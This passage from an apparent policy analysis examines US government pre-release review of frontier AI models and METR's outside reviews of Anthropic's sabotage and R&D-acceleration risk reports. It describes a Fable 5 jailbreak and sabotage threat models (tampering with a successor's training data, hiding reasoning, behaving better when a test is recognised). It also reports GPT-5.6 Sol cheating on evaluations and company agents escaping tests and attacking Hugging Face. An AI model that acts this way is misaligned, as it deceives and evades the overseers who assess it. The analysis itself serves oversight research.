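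Under the order, officials see the model first, then selected partners such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and then the public. Press and legal accounts, such as Mondaq (2026), often leave out the partners' stage and say that the government gets its 30 days before public release. The order sets no length for that stage, so the public launch could follow the government's tests by a day or by several months.

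The section ends by stating that it doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order also doesn't ask the NSA's director to decide whether a model should be released. Suppose the secret threshold were 10 of the 40 hacking exercises that Heron's developer used. Heron completed 11 with its code-running tool, so the director would designate it. The designation would mean only that Heron is good at hacking, not that releasing it would be too dangerous. Tests like these go further than verification because officials produce their own evidence instead of checking the developer's, but the officials don't draw any conclusion about risk from it.

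Choosing the trusted partners comes closer to a risk judgment, because officials have to consider who can safely have the model. Liang and colleagues wanted their review board to make this kind of narrow decision.

The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't be a covered model. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and the review could be too short to find the risks.

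The government had tested models before. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Those agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for informing the public about the tests. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of $15 million. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, says this is too small for systematic testing. CAISI used to publish some of its assessments, but *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop.

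Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, Newsday reported. Ten days later, Anthropic received a different kind of order.

### The export controls on Fable 5

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against misuse. On 12 June, within days of the launch, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. It relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Mondaq reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and that nobody had used these controls to restrict access to a frontier model before. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

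The best account of the grounds for the directive is the company's own. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

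Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the problem down. But when Sexton wrote in August, the administration still hadn't explained its decision, so outsiders couldn't compare the two sides' evidence. Sexton, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that another company found the jailbreak and alerted officials who hadn't been involved in the model's earlier testing.

Anthropic said that in the earlier testing, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that every model is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that a general rule of recalling any model with one would halt nearly all new releases.

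If that account is right, the disagreement was partly about the standard for withdrawing a model. Heron's filter let through three of 100 requests for attack code. A reviewer needs some way to tell a minor gap from a serious one, because withdrawing models for any gap would leave none on the market, and ignoring every gap would leave little point in testing the filter.

Anthropic later began working on a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Quartz (2026) reports that they plan to score a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of abilities it covers, how easily someone could use it as a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. If a reworded request got Heron to find one flaw that two older models also find, it would score low on the first two measures. A sentence that anyone could copy from a web forum to unlock everything Heron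 can do would score high on all four. The scale doesn't determine what score is too high, but a government could use it to state a threshold publicly.

The controls were also poorly matched to the danger because they restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access.

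On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Anthropic and a named department spokesman confirmed to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days and the loss of access 19, which probably explains why sources differ by a day.

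The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's published promises included giving the government more early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). "Alignment" could mean anything from fixing the jailbreak to serving foreign policy, so the next developer has little idea of what to fix.

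### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when it released the model as a limited preview on 26 June. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said it was limiting the release at the government's request.

Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources. The Information relied on two people familiar with Sam Altman's remarks to his staff. One source told Axios that the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy made the request, citing security concerns (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

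It is also unclear how much control officials had over who could use the model. In its post, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government approved the participation of around 20 companies, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, describes case-by-case approval. Officials were judging the risk of giving a company the model if they could strike it off the list, but not if they only received the list.

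OpenAI also said the government supported a wider launch soon if further testing raised no concerns. This condition gave the request some of the effect of a veto, though OpenAI seems to have had no legal duty to comply. The company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and De Mooy thinks developers probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying.

On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the restrictions had ended. According to its unnamed source, CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. If so, CAISI tested the model before the framework the order called for was finished, even though the order gives it only a consulting role through its parent institute.

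### The secret framework

The administration completed the framework on 1 August, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It showed the framework to selected technology companies, but generally not to smaller developers or those that publish their models' weights. Within a week, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the developers left out were unhappy. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy strengthens the biggest companies and leaves everyone else to guess at the rules.

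Because the framework is secret, a developer that has read it could know which level of review it provides, but its competitors, its customers and the public can't. The framework may only measure hacking ability, as the June order says. It may also list safeguards that officials expect before a launch, which would make the capability test close to an approval process.

### Objections to secrecy and objections to risk judgment

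Third Way, the Cato Institute and Anthropic all want Congress to replace this arrangement with a law, though they don't want the same one.

Sexton makes Third Way's case for compulsory review before release. He argues that the government already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and wouldn't let their makers withdraw from the process, as AI developers can. He wants reviewers to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" and to block any model that fails. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first, and any block would be temporary and as reversible as possible. He argues that this wouldn't give the government a new veto, because the White House already has one in practice.

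Sexton would give the job either to CAISI, with a budget of at least $100 million a year, or to private auditors licensed by the government. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but a president could put pressure on it. Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the developers would pay them. Sexton doesn't say how much risk a model could pose and still pass, so his reviewers would face the same decision that divided the bird flu board, and they too would have no agreed threshold.

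Before Trump signed the order, the Center for Data Innovation argued against compulsory approval. It compared AI models to software, publishing and speech, for which American law mostly punishes harm afterwards instead of requiring permission. The comparison works better for a model that answers questions than for one that can break into a network by itself. The Center also argued that foreign developers would keep releasing powerful models, including ones that anyone can download. This limits what a refusal can achieve, but even a short delay can be useful. If a foreign company is going to publish a model as good as Heron in two months, blocking Heron gives hospitals two more months to repair their software.

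The Center mainly feared that the government would use an approval power for political ends. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Department of War over how the military could use its models, and the Center warned that the dispute would have looked very different if the government could hold up the company's commercial releases. Within weeks the government did hold them up, citing a security concern, even though no law required its approval. The Center was right to worry about this power, but rejecting a licensing law doesn't remove it.

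Londoño, in his essay for the Cato Institute, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than formal licensing, which would at least include published reasons and a right of appeal. He wants a law limited to significant risks instead of FDA-style approval. He also says the Fable 5 episode shows that companies will probably face retaliation if they don't submit to the tests. But he reports that Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model, which suggests instead that a company can cooperate and still have no protection.

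De Mooy accepts that the government may review models before release, and asks what would make the process fair. She thinks a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions:

- What makes a model subject to review?
- How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
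- What will the public learn, and when?

These are objections to secrecy and unlimited discretion, not to risk judgment as such. A reviewer could judge risk and still pass this test if it worked under published rules, with deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal. Even a review that only checked disclosure would fail if its rules were secret.

Some secrecy makes sense, because if the NSA published its exact tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials worry about. In response, De Mooy cites export control, where for decades the government published the strength of encryption, in bits, that would trigger the rules but kept its methods of assessment classified. The government could do the same for Heron by announcing that it will review any model that can break into a typical company's network without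 human help, while keeping the design of the test network secret.

Her answer to the second question is more debatable. She wants the developer to be free to release the model when the time limit runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their reasons. This would stop officials from blocking a model by delaying indefinitely. But if a difficult test took 40 days and the limit was 30, the developer could publish the weights before anyone knew the result. A longer limit for downloadable models would reduce that danger.

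Sexton raises the problem of officials using review for political ends when he asks whether they would have issued a similar order over a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable as Fable 5. The comparison he cites covers programming, so it is weak evidence of which model was more dangerous. No public document shows that officials acted against Anthropic for political reasons, but nobody can rule this out without seeing their evidence and reasoning.

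Publication would only partly solve this problem. Officials who dislike a company could still interpret ambiguous evidence against it, even if they had to publish their reasons. They would have less room to do this when checking whether a report has a signature, so the objection does count against risk judgment. Setting the threshold in advance and giving the decision to a body the president can't easily direct would weaken the objection but not remove it.

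Publishing the framework would remove only part of large companies' advantage. Small developers could read the same rules as OpenAI, but they still couldn't afford to keep a team of experts in Washington during the tests. Any thorough review imposes that cost, even one that only verifies the developer's statements. A published capability threshold would spare most small developers the cost, because they could see that their models fall well below it.

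Customers can gain an advantage too. De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organizations have early access to models, with no published criteria for joining them. A bank with early access could repair its software weeks before a rival without it.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would put parts of this process into law, but the most prominent ones don't require anyone to decide before release whether a model is too dangerous.

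| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier models | Discussion draft released in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Make licensed auditors report an imminent catastrophic risk, and let the commerce secretary suspend the model | Introduced on 23 July 2026; still before Congress in late October |
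| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act | Require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment | H.R. 6356; still a proposal in July 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it | Still a proposal in August 2026 |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote both the Great American AI draft and the FRONTIER Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can then issue an emergency order, even while the developer is still building the model. The auditor therefore has to judge risk, but only to decide whether it meets that threshold. Like California's proposed shutdown power, this would do little about Heron at release. If the auditor thought Heron was dangerous but saw no imminent catastrophe, this reporting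 duty wouldn't apply and the launch could go ahead.

The draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress has a similar 72-hour rule but lets only a federal judge suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act gives that power to the head of the department that issued the Fable 5 directive. Sexton objects that this leaves the decision open to political pressure. The FRONTIER Act would at least tie the decision to an auditor's finding, a safeguard Anthropic did not have in June.

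### The September accord

While Congress considered these bills, the White House turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

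Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and chemical or biological threats, and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls work, and so would an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

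The auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is mainly verification, because the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If Heron's developer intends its filter to stop 95 per cent of requests for attack code and it stops 97 per cent, the filter is operating as intended, and the auditor doesn't have to assess whether the remaining 3 per cent is too dangerous.

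The auditor may have to go further to check the companies' promise to ensure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Checking a control with that purpose would mean judging whether the developer's tests are good enough to show that the control works, which is adequacy review. But the auditor's job under the accord doesn't include judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and companies don't have to wait for the audit before releasing a model.

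The arrangement resembles how large public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. But financial auditors apply accounting standards that the company didn't write. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, so six large companies will be writing rules that smaller ones may later have to follow. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings could also raise antitrust concerns.

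On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other officials. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

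Clayton has talked mostly about what happens after something goes wrong. He told an interviewer on 17 October that developers are responsible if their products hack a website, and that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports (MeriTalk, 2026). He gave the example of AI agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing by Anthropic. Such reports, like those California already requires, wouldn't require anyone to judge a model before its release.

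The task force and the six companies met on 3 December and set the accord's first deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and have announced a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

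On this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards the auditor will check. That could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards stricter, but it would later be judging its own work. Under the accord, the auditor's reports go to the board committee, with no commitment to publish them.

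## Outside reviews of AI companies' own risk reports

The nonprofit METR has published its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, whereas the auditors in the White House accord report to a company's board. In each report, Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk of some kind of catastrophe, and METR examines the argument and says whether it agrees. These reviews are the most direct evidence of whether outsiders can judge such risks.

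### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's first report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own and that help cause a catastrophe later. For example, a model helping to build its successor might tamper with the successor's training data. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise as practice for duties the company might later take on under its safety framework. They concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible".

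They reached this conclusion by listing nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage and assessing what stood in the way of each, not by calculating the probability of a catastrophe. They also made three claims that counted against all nine: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. An outsider can examine claims like these one at a time. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the first and mostly agreed with the other two.

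METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of the company's capability thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, but couldn't publish the answers.

Anthropic had to correct one of those answers. It first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who only checked that every question had an answer would have missed this.

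METR had less success with other checks, so much of its review relied on what Anthropic told it. It wanted to compare the accounts of employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimate of how much it had scaled up training between models.

METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals more or less by instinct, without writing about them, so people reading its reasoning would notice nothing. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that recognising a test hadn't made the model behave better. But METR considered hidden bad goals unlikely in a model with such limited abilities, and agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of the review had six significant and 17 minor objections. The final version had three significant and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had improved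 its report.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions about it and graded each step of the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives these verdicts on the four main claims and the conclusion:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
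|---|---|---|
| Its training was relatively unlikely to produce stable dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its planning and hidden reasoning made ambitious sabotage very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |
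| The overall risk was very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Yes |

The second claim means little without the third, because a test that finds nothing is reassuring only if the model couldn't have fooled it. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release wouldn't have had that evidence. The evidence is also stronger for some dangers than others, since a model good at sabotage would try to avoid visible incidents.

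METR explained how particular facts changed its views. For example, one experiment tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes.

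Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version of its risk report. METR read them and found that publishing them would have harmed the company somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage could have stayed in. It also objected to two of the labels, including one that described a passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive. This kind of review partly addresses the worry that a developer will hide embarrassing results by calling them dangerous, because an outsider who has read the full text can say whether the cuts are honest.

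METR's other large objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought so, but two had originally answered that this was already possible and three that it was likely. Anthropic then asked those five to clarify what they had meant, but did not contact any of the employees whose answers suggested the model could not replace a researcher.

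The same survey was the main evidence in another Anthropic report, on whether its models could automate scientific research and so speed up dangerous discoveries. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had miscounted by recording a negative answer for one of the five, who had never directly answered the question. The answer options were a bigger problem, because the most sceptical was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A group of employees who all put the chance at 40 per cent would have produced the same result as a group who all put it at 1 per cent.

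METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but judged that the report's evidence was not enough to show this. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated an important field of science.

METR also wrote a second version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount. In it, METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence but still found the evidence inadequate. A reviewer who checked only disclosure would therefore have asked Anthropic to rewrite one sentence and then passed the report. Finding that the survey couldn't support the conclusion required a review of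 whether the evidence was adequate.

A serious weakness of both 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6 was that Anthropic could have vetoed their publication. It didn't, and the only change it obtained was that METR made one minor point vaguer. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people might have noticed if a review had never appeared. METR wants companies to give up this veto. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for this work, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and credits to run them. An evaluator that depends on access has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

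### The August 2026 report

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion three times, which might mean that the risks were low or that METR was too easily convinced. Its next review is better evidence of its independence because METR had seen a private version of the report that was less reassuring than the public one.

Anthropic's August 2026 report covered its models as of 15 July and considered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has safeguards for them. In the public version, Anthropic said that the work had become significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher,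 but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

The public sentence was arguably true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would probably have imagined a figure well below two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A reviewer who checked only whether each published statement was accurate might have let this one pass.

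METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published a broader study of the company the same day. Its researchers had examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, from mid-August to late October. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true rate could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

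That range is wide, but whether it's too wide depends on what the reviewer has to decide. If Anthropic's threshold had been a factor of 1.2 or of 4, METR could have said fairly confidently whether the company had crossed it. The actual threshold was a factor of two, which lies in the middle of the range, so METR couldn't say with that confidence.

METR was also as sceptical of alarming evidence as it had been of the reassuring 16-person survey. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, partly because the employees had answered with little thought and partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

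Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too, which would worsen the danger METR described.

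He may be right, since the details could help a competitor. But the arrangement he describes requires the public to trust a reviewer it can't check, much as it had to trust the bird flu board. Even people with the evidence may interpret the threshold differently. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of her colleagues' study, thought Anthropic had already passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR officially said only that crossing the early-warning threshold by July was plausible. The dates may explain part of the difference, because her colleagues' study ran until October.

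### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Developers have to make decisions with the same poor evidence, and some treat a model as having a dangerous ability if they can't show that it doesn't. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level for hacking in its safety framework. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, and two days later it began a limited release, reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

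Anthropic's September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 shows where such a rule must stop applying. The company has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with new ones (CB-2). It found that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. To put a model below CB-2, the company needs evidence of what the model can't do, which is harder to get than evidence of what it can do.

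The rule moves the burden of proof from people who fear the model to people who want to release it. Suppose Heron completes 11 of the 40 hacking exercises with one attempt at each, and its developer's best guess is that it would complete between 13 and 26 if it could keep trying. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards at 20. Because the range includes 20, nobody can prove whether Heron has crossed the threshold. Under the rule, the developer must therefore add the safeguards, whereas it would add none if someone else had to prove that Heron had crossed the threshold. Neither decision uses an estimate of the probability of a cyberattack.

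As with drug approval, this also gives the developer a reason to run better tests. A test with repeated attempts might show that Heron completes only 15 exercises, and then the developer would not have to pay for the safeguards.

Under the rule, a reviewer assesses whether the developer's evidence excludes the dangerous ability, rather than assessing the risk itself. That is adequacy review, and METR has shown that outsiders can do it. But someone still has to decide how much doubt may remain, and the rule is strict only if that limit is strict. Anthropic used its staff survey to rule out an ability even though the most confident answer respondents could give was a chance below 50 per cent. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent. Either figure could satisfy a framework that only tells the company to "rule out" the ability.

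The rule also doesn't determine what happens once a model is in the higher category. OpenAI released Astra after classifying it as Critical, because it considered its safeguards good enough. That decision may have been sound, but it depended on a judgment about the remaining risk, which the rule doesn't cover. The rule will also become less useful if tests don't improve. A developer that can't exclude the most dangerous abilities in any of its new models will put them all in the top category, and the category will no longer help anyone tell them apart.

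### How much the measurements can support

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues is a particularly good source for reviewers who want to know whether AI models help amateurs with biology, because it measured this directly, unlike a test made up of biology questions. The researchers gave 153 novices laboratory work, some with help from AI models of mid-2025 and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

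The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, which are too few successes to conclude that the models didn't help. The true effect of the AI could plausibly have been anything from about ten percentage points worse to about seven points better. At the upper end of that range, AI help would roughly double a beginner's chance of finishing. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

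The trial does set a rough upper limit on how much those models helped novices, which a developer needs to rule out a danger. Whether the limit is low enough depends on how many people might try to make a weapon and how much harm one successful attempt would do. A reviewer also can't learn much from the trial about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the ones Hong and colleagues tested.

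More participants would have made the biology trial more precise, but more data wouldn't have solved the problem with METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

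The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. Counting cheating as failure makes sense, since a student who finds the answer sheet hasn't solved the problem. But a model that gets around the rules of a test may also have been able to do the task properly, and a reviewer worried about sabotage will care about the cheating itself. A company with a threshold of 40 hours could place the model on either side of it by choosing a scoring rule, which is a good reason to choose the rule before running the test.

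METR is also running out of difficult tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of that model, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Tests are therefore becoming least able to set upper limits on capability for the models where those limits matter most. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the limits even harder to set.

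Reviewers can still sometimes judge risk. METR combined several weak measurements with what it knew about the training and use of Opus 4.6, and concluded that the risk from the model was very low. This worked because the model seemed to be far below the dangerous level. As models get closer to that level, the same measurement errors will more often leave reviewers unable to tell whether a model has reached it.

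### What a reviewer should certify

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels that would show the public how much an auditor had taken on trust. These would have been useful for METR's reviews, which varied in how much METR could check. In 2025 METR interviewed one employee and couldn't check the company's computing figures, while in 2026 it spent 11 weeks with internal data. People should have more confidence in its later findings about what was happening inside Anthropic. But even the highest assurance level wouldn't settle whether a factor of 1.97 is close enough to two to need a warning.

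Homewood and colleagues discuss reviews of whether a company has followed its own safety framework. This is often easier than judging risk. For example, anyone can check whether a company published a report on time. But if a framework requires action once AI has made research twice as fast, the reviewer must estimate how much faster research has become. METR's study took 11 weeks and ended with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. A compliance review can therefore be as hard as an adequacy review, depending on what the company has promised.

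METR's own method is probably the best of these for a risk report. METR marks each claim separately on whether the company presents its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. In May 2026 this let METR say that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. A reviewer who could only pass or fail the report would have had to leave out half of that finding.

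The three marks would also help an official who had to act on them. When the evidence is weak but the reviewer agrees with the conclusion for other reasons, the official might let the release go ahead and demand better evidence next time. The case for a delay is much stronger if the reviewer has no other reason to agree.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work there. The aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

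Anthropic's terms for six METR researchers fix the worst problem with the earlier reviews. The researchers received work laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. It can still ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may describe what it had to leave out and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

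Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR is so far the only one at the top level. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's permission but see less than METR. Those at the bottom level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

An evaluator inside the company can ask about things missing from the file. In the 2025 pilot, METR learned about the pressure on the model's reasoning only because one of its questions happened to touch on it. Someone who can talk to the engineers and read their internal messages is much more likely to discover a mistake like that. She could have asked any of Heron's testers what they did and learned that they had left out the code-running tool.

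The arrangement is still voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, whereas the nonprofits it was talking to would use their own money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. A firm in Accenture's position could lose that other business, as well as the evaluation contract, if it published a damaging report.

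On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. No law requires OpenAI to keep that promise, so if it doesn't, the assessors can only complain.

METR is now, in effect, the public's investigator at both of the companies whose agents escaped from tests in 2026. It has investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and is investigating Anthropic's incidents. METR probably has both roles more because qualified evaluators are scarce than because anyone planned it. If it makes a systematic mistake, such as trusting a test that models have learned to recognise, there may be no second group with the same access to catch it.

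### Reviewing each release or reviewing on a schedule

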